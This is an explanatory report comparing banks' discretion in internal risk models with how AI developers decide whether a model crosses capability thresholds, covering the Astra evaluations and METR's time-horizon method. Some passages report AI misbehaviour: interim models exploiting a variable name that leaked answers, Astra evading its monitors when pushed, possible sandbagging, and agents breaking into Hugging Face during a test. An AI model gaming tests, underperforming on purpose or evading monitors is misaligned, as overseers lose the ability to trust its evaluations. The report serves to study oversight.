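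The EBA's *Report on the 2025 credit risk benchmarking exercise*, published in June 2026, tracks the average estimates of the same group of banks over about ten years. Among 40 banks that lend to companies, the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles of average PD narrowed from 3.5 percentage points in 2015 to 2.5 in 2025. The range for the middle half of the banks stayed about the same, so the gap narrowed because banks with unusually high or low estimates moved closer to the rest. PDs for mortgages and for loans to financial institutions also converged.

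The EBA suggests that the gap may have narrowed because of work by regulators and supervisors, including a long programme to repair banks' models. That is plausible, but the data are averages for each bank's whole corporate portfolio, so they have the same weakness as the 2013 comparison. A bank's average PD also falls if it stops lending to weak companies. And the gap narrows whether banks with low estimates raise them or banks with high estimates lower them.

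The spread in banks' LGDs showed no clear trend. It was fairly stable for corporate loans and fell slightly for some other kinds of lending. The size of loans relative to their collateral explained only 15% of the variance in banks' average corporate LGDs, even though a bank with more collateral should lose less when a borrower defaults. Among banks with similar, fairly low ratios of loans to collateral, average LGDs still ranged from 10% to 40%. National insolvency laws and courts, which affect how much a lender recovers, may explain some of the differences.

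The EBA also asked supervisors to assess the differences, and received questionnaires covering 87 banks. On average, supervisors considered almost half of the estimates adequate. In several portfolios, they judged about 10–13% of estimates to be unjustifiably low, while the share they judged unjustifiably high rarely exceeded 5%. Purely random errors should be high about as often as low, so the imbalance is some evidence that banks lean towards understatement. However, supervisors may look harder for low estimates, which are the ones they have to correct.

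When the EBA asked how supervisors had used the benchmarking results to identify new cases of possible understatement, 49% of the responses were "not used". The agency said that in many cases supervisors were already dealing with the understatement, through existing measures or the repair programme. If so, the annual comparison often confirms what a supervisor already knows from examining the bank. That makes it less useful for detecting new problems, though it could still help check whether repairs have worked.

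In a newer part of the exercise, the EBA compares the PDs each bank uses for capital with those it estimates for its accounts to decide how much to set aside for bad loans. For ordinary corporate loans under the advanced approach, the accounting PD at the median bank was 81% of the capital PD. The ratio was below 38% at a tenth of the banks and above 175% at another tenth.

Capital and accounting PDs can differ for good reasons. Capital PDs include safety margins and are supposed to be long-run averages, whereas accounting PDs follow current economic conditions. If a bank's accounting PD is much higher than its capital PD, its supervisor has reason to ask why, though the gap doesn't necessarily mean the bank has understated its risk.

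On the trading side, 43 EU banks in 13 jurisdictions took part in the latest exercise. The EBA (2026) reported that differences in value-at-risk remained historically low and that supervisors considered most deviations justified. Value-at-risk calculated for a period of market stress varied more, as did the charge for defaults and changes in credit ratings. The EBA also tested the main part of a new standardised method, in which the regulator prescribes the calculation. Dispersion under this method still averaged 8%, partly because banks converted currencies or sorted shares into sectors differently. Banks' results therefore seem to differ slightly even when banks have little freedom to choose a model.

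### Why agreement is not accuracy

Regulators want to keep some of these differences. A bank that is good at choosing borrowers should have lower PDs than its competitors, and one that lends in a country with slow courts should have higher LGDs. If every bank had to report the same figures for every company loan, the rules would return to something like Basel I, with the distortions that led regulators to allow models.

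The Basel Committee also considers some variety in the models themselves desirable, because banks that all modelled risk in the same way "could create additional financial instability". If every bank used the same model and it underestimated the risk of a certain type of bond, they would all buy too much of it. When the model's estimate of that risk rose, they would all try to sell at once. With several models in use, some banks would probably not have bought those bonds.

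Comparing banks with each other does not show which of them is right. If one bank gives a company a PD of 0.25% and another gives it 1%, at least one of them is wrong, but both could also be wrong if they agreed. In its trading studies, the Committee did not try to judge whether banks' modelling choices were correct or how much variation would be acceptable.

Banks could easily all make the same mistake. They may have data from the same run of good years, buy models from the same suppliers, or follow the same guidance from a supervisor. Suppose ten banks all assign a PD of 0.5% to a group of companies whose true PD is 1%. Each would be required to hold a quarter less capital than it should, but neither condition for an investigation under Article 78(4) would apply, since no bank diverges from its peers and the results are not dispersed.

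If an eleventh bank then correctly estimates the PD at 1%, it becomes the outlier. The law does not require its supervisor to correct an estimate just because it is higher than other banks' estimates. But the bank must hold a third more capital than its competitors for the same loans, so it has a reason to lower its estimate to match theirs.

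## Whether banks disagreed honestly or understated risk

When one bank estimates a company's one-year probability of default at 0.25% and another estimates it at 1%, the lower figure may come from better knowledge of the company, a different statistical method, by chance few past defaults among similar borrowers, or a wish to hold less capital. The company's later performance doesn't show which explanation is right, because under either estimate it will probably still be paying its debts a year later.

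The right remedy depends on why banks' estimates differ. If the difference is legitimate, for example because one bank is better at recovering money, no remedy is needed. Errors can be too high or too low, and more data should reduce them. But if a bank tends to understate risk because low estimates reduce the capital it must hold, more data won't help much.

Ordinary errors can also leave a bank with too little capital. Suppose 300 companies each have a true PD of 1%, and a bank with equal loans to all of them estimates 0.5% for 200 and 2% for the other 100. Its average PD is right, but because the risk-weight formula is concave, its average risk weight is 84.7% instead of 92.3% (at an LGD of 45%), and it holds 8% less capital than it should.

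Researchers can infer banks' motives from thousands of estimates, but not from one. If banks are only making mistakes, their estimates should be no lower when a low figure saves them money than when it doesn't. Researchers have therefore looked for pairs of estimates that should match, but where the bank gains more from a low figure in one than in the other.

### PDs that counted and PDs that did not

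The way Germany introduced Basel II in 2007 produced such pairs. Of the 1,603 German banks that Behn and colleagues studied, 45 applied to use the IRB approach, and those 45 made about half of the loans. They switched their portfolios in stages because supervisors had to approve the models behind each one, which could take up to five years. A bank still reported PDs for the portfolios awaiting approval, but those PDs did not affect its capital requirement.

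Using the German central bank's register of loans of at least €1.5 million, for 2008 to 2012, Behn and colleagues found that probabilities of default (PDs) used to set capital requirements were 22–29% lower than PDs that were not, for the same company in the same year. For example, suppose a toolmaker borrows from two banks, one that has moved its corporate loans to the internal ratings-based approach (IRB) and one that is waiting for approval. Both should arrive at about the same PD, but if the waiting bank's was 0.50%, the other bank's would typically be between 0.36% and 0.39%. Correcting a gap of that size at the median PD of 0.38% would raise the capital requirement by 12.5–17.5%.

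The gap remained after adjusting for how optimistic each bank was in each year, so a few generally optimistic banks cannot explain it. It also does not seem to come from banks switching their worst models first. Supervisors wanted evidence that a model worked before they approved it, and the models for IRB loans were slightly better at distinguishing future defaulters from other borrowers.

The PDs of loans under IRB averaged 1.8%, against 2.6% for the loans still waiting, but slightly more of the IRB loans defaulted in a typical year. Initial write-offs were about the same, and final loss rates were 0.64 to 0.78 percentage points higher on the IRB portfolios. Banks also charged higher interest on IRB loans, 8.8% on average against 7.9%, and the difference held for loans to the same company in the same period. Lenders usually charge more when they expect more risk, so the banks may have known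 of risks that their PDs didn't reflect.

The interest rates are the weakest part of this evidence. The register does not record them, so Behn and colleagues worked them out from repayment patterns and companies' accounts, and could do so for only 11,759 yearly observations. A bank may also charge more because the borrower has few other lenders.

Behn and colleagues also calculated that replacing the reported PDs with actual default rates for all the IRB loans would raise required capital on the unsecured part by €34.7 billion, or 76%. This effect is much larger than the comparison within companies implies, partly because it includes every reason why defaults exceeded PDs. A PD is supposed to be a long-run average, so defaults should exceed it in a recession.

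The recession of 2008–09 does not explain all of the shortfall. PDs on IRB loans were below the default rate in each of the five years, including during the recovery. For loans still waiting to move to IRB, the same banks' PDs were close to the default rate in 2008 and slightly above it afterwards. The 76% is best read as the total error in the PDs used to set capital requirements, and the 22–29% as the part that can be attributed with most confidence to that use.

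About €24 billion of the €34.7 billion comes from the quarter of loans with the lowest PDs. The average PD there was 0.06% and the default rate was 0.53%, almost nine times as high. In the riskiest quarter, defaults were only 1.2 times as high as the PDs. Some of this contrast would appear even without bias, because sorting loans by their reported PDs puts loans whose PDs are too low by chance into the lowest quarter. But chance errors alone would also make PDs too high in the riskiest quarter, where defaults still exceeded PDs.

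### Why the bias appeared in new loans

Behn and colleagues found no significant change in borrowers' PDs when existing lending relationships moved to IRB, even though lower PDs would then have reduced the bank's capital requirements.

They did find a difference between IRB loans that banks had made in the 12 months before the 2007 reform and those made in the 12 months after it. In 2009, PDs on the later loans fell short of actual default rates by 0.8 percentage points more than PDs on the earlier loans did. In 2010, the difference was 1 point. Loans that stayed outside IRB showed no such difference, which suggests that the cause wasn't just that 2007 was a bad year to lend.

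Behn and colleagues think banks understated risk where supervisors were least likely to notice. If the PDs of a whole portfolio dropped in the month it moved to IRB, the supervisor would ask why, but a new loan has no earlier PD for comparison. The bank could not change an approved model without permission, but some inputs, such as the quality of a company's managers, are matters of judgement, so a loan officer could get a lower PD by leaving out a few doubts about the managers.

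A more innocent explanation is the winner's curse. Suppose five banks assess a company whose true PD is 1%, and their estimates are 0.6%, 0.8%, 1%, 1.2% and 1.4%. The estimates are right on average, but the bank at 0.6% needs the least capital for the loan and can offer the best price. It therefore wins the business, and its 0.6% estimate enters the register. Under the old rules, an optimistic model gave a bank no such advantage.

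The lending data fit this explanation fairly well. Banks that adopted IRB increased their lending by about 9% relative to other banks, and by more to companies with low PDs. Behn and colleagues cannot rule this explanation out, but they point to the higher interest rates as evidence against it, since a bank that believed its own low PD would have had no reason to charge extra. They do not accuse the banks of fraud. Under either explanation, linking capital to the estimates made the estimates less accurate, and the banks had less capital than the rules intended.

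### Banks that share a loan

In a syndicated loan, several banks lend jointly to one borrower, so supervisors can directly compare the probabilities of default (PDs) that the banks assign to that borrower. Researchers can then check whether the low PDs come from banks that are short of capital.

In the 2014 version of their paper, Plosser and Santos used US supervisory data from 2010 to 2013 on 15 very large banks and more than 7,500 borrowers. They compared each bank's estimate of a borrower's probability of default (PD) with the median estimate in the same loan syndicate. One bank's PDs were on average 25% below the median and another's were 69% above it. Banks with less capital tended to report lower PDs. When a bank's Tier 1 ratio, which counts only the capital best able to absorb losses, was one percentage point lower, its PDs tended to be about 0.07 percentage points lower. Across whole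 loan portfolios, the gap between thinly and well-capitalised banks was as large as one percentage point.

Like any comparison between banks, this one cannot show whose PDs were accurate. But the way capital ratios are calculated does not explain why banks with low ratios reported low PDs, since lower PDs raise the ratio. Plosser and Santos found that a bank's PDs fell relative to other banks' as its own capital fell, so the pattern cannot be explained only by some banks being consistently less cautious about both capital and borrowers.

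They also compared PDs with the interest rates banks set when they arranged loans. A bank that was merely optimistic should set rates using its optimistic PDs, so the two should still move together. At banks with less capital, PDs and other loan details explained less of the variation in rates, which suggests that those banks knew things about borrowers that they left out of their PDs. But only eight banks had enough loans for this test.

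Other studies of shared borrowers found that banks often disagreed, but found little sign that particular banks consistently estimated higher or lower risk than others. *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?* (Firestone and Rezende, 2013) examined 659 loans that at least two of nine large US banks held in May 2011. Half of the pairs of estimated probabilities of default (PDs) for the same loan differed by more than 0.17 percentage points, when the median PD was 0.36%. Yet only three banks differed systematically from the median bank, two with lower estimates and one with higher. *An analysis of the consistency of banks' internal ratings* (Berg and Koziol, 2017) compared the PDs that 40 banks in Germany gave to 17,000 companies. The PDs for a single company varied widely, but differences between banks explained only 5% of the variation.

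A small consistent bias can affect capital more than large random errors. Suppose a bank's PDs are off by half in either direction on individual loans and are also 10% too low overall. Across 1,000 similar loans, the large errors nearly cancel out in the average PD, but the 10% bias remains. Berg and Koziol's 5% figure therefore does not contradict the findings of Behn and colleagues, who studied the same country and years.

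Firestone and Rezende's data were also poorly suited to finding understatement. The data covered a single point in time, PDs varied enormously, and fewer than 2% of the loans were to private companies. The nine banks' estimates did not yet determine their capital, because US supervisors were still running a trial period under the old rules. Some of the banks in Plosser and Santos's data were in the same position, so the pattern there must partly reflect banks preparing models that would determine their capital later.

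The nine banks disagreed much more consistently about LGDs. Seven differed systematically from the median bank, with the lowest almost 13 percentage points below it and the highest more than 17 above. With identical loans and PDs, the bank with the highest LGDs would need twice as much capital as the one with the lowest.

The disagreement over LGDs is the largest in capital terms, but it shows the least evidence of self-interest. Legitimate differences are much more plausible for LGDs because banks pursue troubled borrowers differently, and the rules let them choose how to discount later payments and whether to count very small loans. The nine banks also held larger shares of the loans to which they gave lower LGDs, as they would if they believed their own figures, though they might instead have worked harder to lower the LGDs on their largest loans. Plosser and Santos found no link between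 a bank's LGDs and its capital.

The most recent study gives the least support to the idea that banks deliberately understate risk. Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues (2026), in *Banking on Disagreement*, used Federal Reserve data on US syndicates from 2014 to 2025. The highest and lowest probabilities of default (PDs) that banks assigned to the same loan differed by a median of 0.51 percentage points, nearly as much as the median PD itself. But banks close to their minimum capital did not report lower PDs on average.

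Jin and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to differences in banks' methods and information. They used each bank's other loans to estimate how it turns facts such as a company's profits, debt and size into a PD. For transport companies, some banks gave profitability about four times as much weight as others, and banks' methods changed little over time. Banks also gave lower PDs to companies they had dealt with for longer, perhaps because they knew those companies better. The estimated methods are only a rough guide, however, as they explained 54% of the variation in PDs across banks' wider portfolios but only about 12% in the syndicated loans.

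Banks also seem to act on their PDs. Banks with higher PDs than the rest of the syndicate were more likely to leave it within a year, and loans on which banks disagreed more carried higher interest rates. Neither would be likely if banks produced PDs only for the regulator.

Jin and colleagues say they cannot rule out bias. Their data could hide it because some of the banks did not use their own models for capital, and supervisors may have stopped the worst practices by 2014. Plosser and Santos's result may apply only to the 15 banks they studied in the years after the financial crisis. The German evidence is stronger than either American study because it compares estimates that affected capital requirements with estimates that did not, while the American studies have to infer a bank's motive from its capital.

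### Trading losses

A bank may wait years to learn whether its probability-of-default estimates were right, but it can check its estimates of trading risk every day. If its value-at-risk is correct at the 99% level, its trading loss should exceed that figure on about one day in 100. If losses exceed it too often, the figure was too low. The same test should apply to cautious and reckless banks, because a riskier portfolio should have a higher value-at-risk.

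Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, counted these breaches at 16 large American, Canadian and European banks from 2002 to 2013. A quarter has about 63 trading days, so each bank should have averaged about 0.63 breaches a quarter. The actual average was close to that, at 0.54, but it was 0.09 in the calm years to 2006 and 1.52 in 2007–09. UBS, a Swiss bank, had as many as 25 in a single quarter.

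Volatile markets would cause breaches at honest banks too, so Begley and colleagues compared banks within the same quarter and controlled for each bank's usual number of breaches. When a bank's ratio of equity to assets fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more breaches in the following quarter, bringing the total to about three times the normal rate.

Some banks may have been unprepared for the crisis, and so lost capital while using an outdated risk model, without any intention to mislead. Begley and colleagues try to address this possibility using a threshold in the rules. A bank with five or more breaches in a year faces closer scrutiny and a higher capital charge. Once it has crossed that threshold, it has already incurred much of the penalty for being caught and has less reason to avoid another breach. Banks just above the threshold had almost five times as many breaches in the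 next quarter as banks just below it.

That jump is large, and the quality of banks' models is unlikely to change so sharply at exactly five breaches, so the result supports the idea that incentives affected the figures. It doesn't fully separate incentives from bad modelling, because a bank with five breaches has probably had a somewhat worse model, or a rougher year, than a bank with four.

### When understatement is most likely

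Thin capital is the best-supported predictor of understated risk. The evidence from syndicates and trading losses supports it, and Behn and colleagues also found that, among IRB loans to the same company in the same year, banks with less capital reported lower PDs. PDs were well below actual default rates at banks with capital ratios up to 9.9%, and above them at banks with ratios over 16.7%. Jin and colleagues' result is the main evidence against thin capital as a predictor.

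Begley and colleagues found that the link between low equity and breaches was stronger when the whole financial system was under stress and after a bank's share price had done badly, which is when selling new shares is hardest. If they are right, self-reported risk is least reliable in a crisis, when supervisors most need to know which banks are weak.

Understatement also seems more likely when outsiders know little about the asset. In Plosser and Santos's data, the link between thin capital and low PDs was much weaker for public companies, which publish accounts and often have credit ratings, than for private ones. Behn and colleagues found less understatement for German companies with external ratings, though only 0.1% of the companies they studied had them. By contrast, Firestone and Rezende found more systematic differences in PDs for rated public companies than for others, but they had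 only half as many observations of the others.

The evidence on whether banks understate more for safe or risky borrowers looks contradictory. Behn and colleagues found the bias greatest for the safest companies. They attribute this to the concave formula, because a small cut in a low PD saves so much capital. Plosser and Santos found that thin capital mattered most for the riskiest borrowers, and they use the same formula to explain it, because a high PD needs a bigger cut to save the same amount. Since the formula can explain both results, neither gives it much support. But the papers also use different units. Plosser and Santos measured the cut in percentage points, which makes the same proportional cut larger for riskier borrowers. For example, a bank that takes a quarter off every PD cuts a PD of 4% by a whole percentage point and a PD of 0.4% by a tenth of a point.

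Wide discretion is the remaining warning sign. In Germany, loans under the advanced approach, where banks estimate loss given default and exposure at default as well as the probability of default (PD), had lower risk weights but higher losses than loans under the foundation approach. Behn and colleagues had too small a sample to confirm this after controlling for differences between banks and borrowers. From 2010 to 2012, PDs were further below actual default rates under the foundation approach than under the advanced approach, perhaps because PD was the only estimate foundation banks could change. Taking some estimates away from banks may therefore give them more reason to understate the ones they still make.

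Banks face similar choices in their trading models. Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova found that reported risk differed systematically with the simulation method, the holding period and the amount of past data a bank used, and that banks with low equity chose less conservative methods. Begley and colleagues found that a bank's value-at-risk rose less in response to past market volatility when its equity was low.

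Discretion also makes understatement hard to prove. German supervisors had to check hundreds of models, usually one at a time, and a single portfolio contains few defaults to test a model against. They could not see the interest rates on the loans, so they could not compare the risk a bank reported for a borrower with the rate it charged.

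## How a developer decides whether its model has crossed a threshold

Banks mostly exercise discretion in the estimates they put into a formula that regulators wrote, but frontier developers have no such formula. To decide whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, a developer makes a series of choices, each of which could reasonably have been different. It imagines how someone could use the model to cause a disaster, describes the ability that would make this possible, tests the model for signs of that ability, and judges whether the results show that the model has it.

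### From a danger to a threshold

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. In each area, a model reaches the High level if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and the Critical level if it could open new ones. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework because models were reaching levels it had mostly described in 2023. OpenAI has not yet published the new version.

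Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, sets thresholds for four kinds of AI capability: helping people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, replacing the rare experts needed to design new ones, sabotaging organisations that rely on the AI, and automating research. Google DeepMind (2025) calls its thresholds "critical capability levels", and in April 2026 it added "tracked capability levels" in some areas.

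A developer first has discretion over which dangers to list. When OpenAI adopted version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, it moved persuasion out of the framework and put nuclear and radiological weapons among the topics that needed more research (*Updating our Preparedness Framework*).

The developer then needs a threat model, an account of who might cause the harm, how, and what stops them now. OpenAI hypothesizes that novices who want a biological weapon mainly lack laboratory skills, especially those learned by doing, so it tests whether a model can supply those skills. If the main obstacle were something else, such as buying the materials, a model could fail every test of laboratory skill and still be dangerous.

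The wording of the threshold leaves more room. Under OpenAI's framework, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can do either of two things without human help:

- find unknown flaws of all severity levels in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and write working attacks (exploits) that use them
- devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a broad goal

A hardened system is one whose makers have added extra defences. The framework's definition does not say how many systems count as "many".

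A model crosses Anthropic's research threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The threshold is also met if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. In Anthropic's example, if more computing power and better algorithms normally make training nine times as effective each year, doubling the pace would make it 81 times (9 × 9) as effective in one year.

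But the threshold is less exact than its numbers make it look. To apply the doubling test, Anthropic has to estimate two things that nobody can observe: how fast AI would have progressed without automated research, and how much of any speedup came from automation rather than from extra staff and computing power.

### Choosing and scoring the tests

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, an account of practice among the industry group's members, describes three common ways to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold. A developer can compare the model's benchmark scores with those of an earlier model it considered safe. It can test whether the model has a particular ability that experts think would-be attackers lack. Or it can have novices work through a simulated version of much of an attack, some with the model and some without, and measure the difference. The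 simulation gives the most direct evidence, but it takes people and time that a developer may not have just before a release.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model that OpenAI released in September, describes how the company judged whether Astra was High in biology. OpenAI compared Astra's score on each of four tests of laboratory knowledge with what it calls an indicative threshold.

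| Test | Questions | Threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published lab protocols | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Hands-on knowledge | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

For the hands-on knowledge test, the threshold is the score a person would get by always giving the experts' most common answer. The other thresholds are roughly the scores that the best fifth of experts reached, in groups of 36, 19 and 12 people. In the group of 12, the threshold depends on the scores of two or three people.

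The last column is there because OpenAI trains its models to refuse dangerous requests, so a low score can reflect refusals rather than a lack of ability. On the hands-on test, Astra's scores correspond to 38 right answers and 16 refusals out of 60. Counting refusals as wrong gives 63%, and counting them as right gives 90%. SecureBio, a nonprofit that also tested Astra, excludes refusals from its own scores, which would give 38 out of 44, or 86%. The threshold is 80%, so the result depends on how the developer treats refusals. OpenAI used the most cautious method, counting refusals as right, which put Astra above three of the four thresholds instead of two.

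OpenAI decided to treat Astra as High in biology as a precaution, and said further laboratory studies might change that decision. It gives no rule for how many of the four test results would have been enough for a High classification. It is also considering retiring two of the three tests that Astra passed, because they may have become so easy that they no longer distinguish between models. That would leave one test on which Astra was above the threshold and one on which it was below.

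Astra scored below the threshold on all four tests for the Critical level in biology. OpenAI had just replaced two of its three older tests. It set the thresholds for the new ones after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it admits that setting them was difficult. Replacing the tests did not change the finding, since Astra also scored far below the old thresholds. OpenAI had good reasons to replace them. In one of the old tests, the name of a variable revealed how many of the answers were right, and some interim versions of the model detected this.

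### How hard to try

A test score also depends on elicitation, including how many attempts the model gets. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of succeeding at a task on each attempt. A developer that allows one attempt will probably record a failure, but one that allows five has a 67% chance of seeing at least one success. In ExploitBench, one of the hacking tests OpenAI ran on Astra, a task earns full credit if any of five attempts takes full control of the target program.

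The result of an evaluation also depends on how long the test runs. OpenAI asked Astra to break into a widely used web browser and let it run up to 64 helper agents at once. Astra took 29 hours to produce its first working attack, so testers who stopped after a day would have reported that it could not break in. The attack worked on a version of the browser that turned out to lack some of the usual defences, and adapting it to the official version took another 12 hours.

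OpenAI describes its results as a lower bound on what a model can do. Developers sometimes test less thoroughly than they intend. Anthropic (2026) still lists on its policy updates page an October 2024 admission that some of its evaluations lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic thought the risk that it had substantially underestimated its models was low.

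Unlike a loan, a model might also deliberately underperform when it is tested. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could do this without being detected. OpenAI did not find that Astra does this unprompted, but the result weakens any conclusion based on a low score.

### Who decides

At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation and the company's leadership decides. The group's advice on Astra drew on a confidential report about the safeguards, and OpenAI published a summary of that report. It is less clear who does the underlying work. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

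Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model had crossed a threshold. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission, has been able to request outside review of Anthropic's risk reports, and it must approve the reviewers. Google DeepMind also judges its own models, and its assessments end in what it calls "explicit determinations of risk acceptability".

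The Frontier Model Forum recommends some separation between the people who build a model and the people who assess it. That should make the assessors more objective, but both groups still work for executives who want to release the model.

The same executives decide what a positive finding requires. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A High model needs them before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development. Anthropic asks for a strong argument that the model won't make a catastrophe significantly more likely. Since version 3.0 (February 2026), its policy has also separated what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures on its own, because if a careful developer stopped, the least careful ones would set the pace of development.

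### Claude Opus 4.6

When Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the company's tests no longer gave a clear answer about whether the model had crossed the relevant threshold. AI R&D-4, the threshold at the time, was the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. If a model crossed this threshold, Anthropic had to identify the main risks of the model pursuing goals its developers did not intend, and explain how it had reduced them.

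Anthropic determined that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but wrote in the same note that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

The difficulty comes partly from how the threshold is worded. To show that a weak model is below it, a developer only needs to find a routine research task that the model fails. Once a model passes most of the tasks that are easy to set and mark, the argument that it is still below the threshold depends on the parts of a junior researcher's job that are hard to test, such as noticing over several weeks that a project is going wrong. People who work with the model every day can have informed opinions about this, but they also work for the developer.

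Anthropic published a sabotage risk report on Opus 4.6 along with the determination. When it launched the previous model, Opus 4.5, it had promised to write such a report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. The report included much of the analysis that crossing the threshold would have required, so wrongly concluding that the model had not crossed it would have done less harm. Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the whole policy. The research threshold in the current version is much higher, since it concerns the entire research staff rather than an entry-level researcher.

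### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI faced the same kind of uncertainty in August 2026 and reached the opposite conclusion. After several days of internal tests and expert assessments, it concluded on the night of August 6 that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical in cybersecurity. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

The developer took precautions because it was still unsure whether Astra had crossed the threshold. It paused only the internal activities involving the model that did not yet meet stricter security controls, and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training and testing.

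A separate event makes the pauses harder to interpret. In July, agents running on other OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company responded by pausing some frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks. It held back certain larger training runs for longer and restarted the largest on August 28. The new safety monitoring added about 20% to computing costs, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

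On September 1, two days before the release, OpenAI announced its final determination that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. The evidence came from several kinds of test:

- On ExploitBench, which uses 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in Chrome, Astra scored 100%. OpenAI suspected that Astra had seen some of these flaws in training, since in one task it failed to exploit the assigned flaw and then used another that it remembered.
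- OpenAI built a second version of the test from 20 flaws that had become public more recently. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and along the way it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.
- Under supervision from experts who were not allowed to help, Astra broke into the browser and also took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.
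- Irregular, an outside security company, gave Astra 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

A developer that wanted to avoid the Critical label could have used the same evidence to argue that one browser and one operating system are not "many" systems, and that Irregular's results counted against the claim. OpenAI's reading seems more sensible, given how much Astra did with so little help, but the threshold's wording did not require it.

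The case is evidence that a developer will sometimes make a finding that costs it money, but weaker evidence about what developers will do in general. The Hugging Face break-in had already drawn public attention to OpenAI's security, and the Critical finding didn't prevent a release within four weeks of the first warning. OpenAI also decided for itself that the model's refusal rate, together with monitoring and restricted access to the most advanced abilities, made the new safeguards good enough. In its tests of attempts to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

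### How this differs from a bank's calculation

| | Bank on the IRB approach | AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity measured | Chance and size of losses on each loan | Whether a model has a described ability |
| Method of combining measurements | The regulator's formula | Judgement by staff and executives |
| Result | A capital ratio | "Yes", "no" or "cannot rule out" |
| Number of measurements | Thousands of loans | A few models, each in a few areas |
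| Trigger | Minimum and buffer set by regulators | Threshold worded by the developer |
| Consequence | Limits that tighten in fixed steps | Safeguards that the developer considers sufficient |

Outsiders cannot check a developer's finding even if they have all the inputs, because no formula converts Astra's test scores into "Critical". Anyone who has a bank's estimates for a loan can calculate the loan's risk weight, so a supervisor who doubts the risk weight can look for the wrong estimate. Someone who doubts a developer's finding may disagree with the threat model, the tests, the effort that went into them or the meaning of a word like "many".

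Developers also don't measure capability in a common unit. OpenAI found that Astra was below High in AI self-improvement, partly because the model fixed 78% of a set of real bugs from OpenAI's own research, less than the indicative threshold. Anthropic's research threshold refers to replacing Anthropic's staff. If each company reports that its model is below its threshold, a reader can't tell which model is closer to being dangerous, so supervisors could not compare developers' findings as they compare banks' estimates of the probability of default.

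Because the result is yes or no, a developer has the most reason to understate its model's capabilities when the model is close to the threshold. A bank, by contrast, saves some capital by lowering almost any estimate of the probability of default (PD). A developer gains nothing from understating its results if the model is far below the threshold, and little if it is so far above that nobody would believe a "no". Close to the threshold, one defensible choice, such as how to count refusals, can decide whether the model needs the extra safeguards. A developer in that position can also change the threshold, as Anthropic did in May 2026 when it revised its wording on new chemical and biological weapons, though it said the aim was to track the threat better.

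Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, and that one developer's idea of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's". It would prefer that third parties decide whose arguments are adequate.

The small number of findings makes bias much harder to detect with statistics. Behn and colleagues could compare thousands of PDs that affected capital with PDs that did not. A developer that assessed five models a year in three areas would make only 15 findings. If self-interest changed one finding in ten, no statistical test could distinguish those one or two a year from honest mistakes. But an examiner could read all the evidence for all 15 findings, which no supervisor can do for a large bank's loans.

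## How reliable developers' own evaluations have proved

Bank supervisors learned most about banks' models by having different parties measure the same risk. Nobody has run a full exercise like this on AI developers, but outside evaluators have measured some models themselves, analyzed the same results with different methods, and checked the evidence behind a few developers' findings. METR has done much of this work.

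### The 50% time horizon

METR often summarises a model's ability as its 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has about an even chance of completing. The model itself usually finishes several times faster than the person.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method. Contractors do most of the tasks against the clock, and METR averages their successful times to get each task's length. The tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of them, training a program to sort items into categories, takes a person about 45 minutes. The AI model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

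Chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50% time horizon, and β measures how quickly the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. METR picks the h and β that best fit the model's successes and failures.

If h is 12 hours and β is 0.6, the curve predicts that the model will succeed at 70% of three-hour tasks, 50% of 12-hour tasks and 40% of 24-hour tasks. Because the success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer, a small change in it changes the horizon a lot. If the model completed 60% of the 12-hour tasks instead of 50%, and β stayed the same, its horizon would be almost 24 hours.

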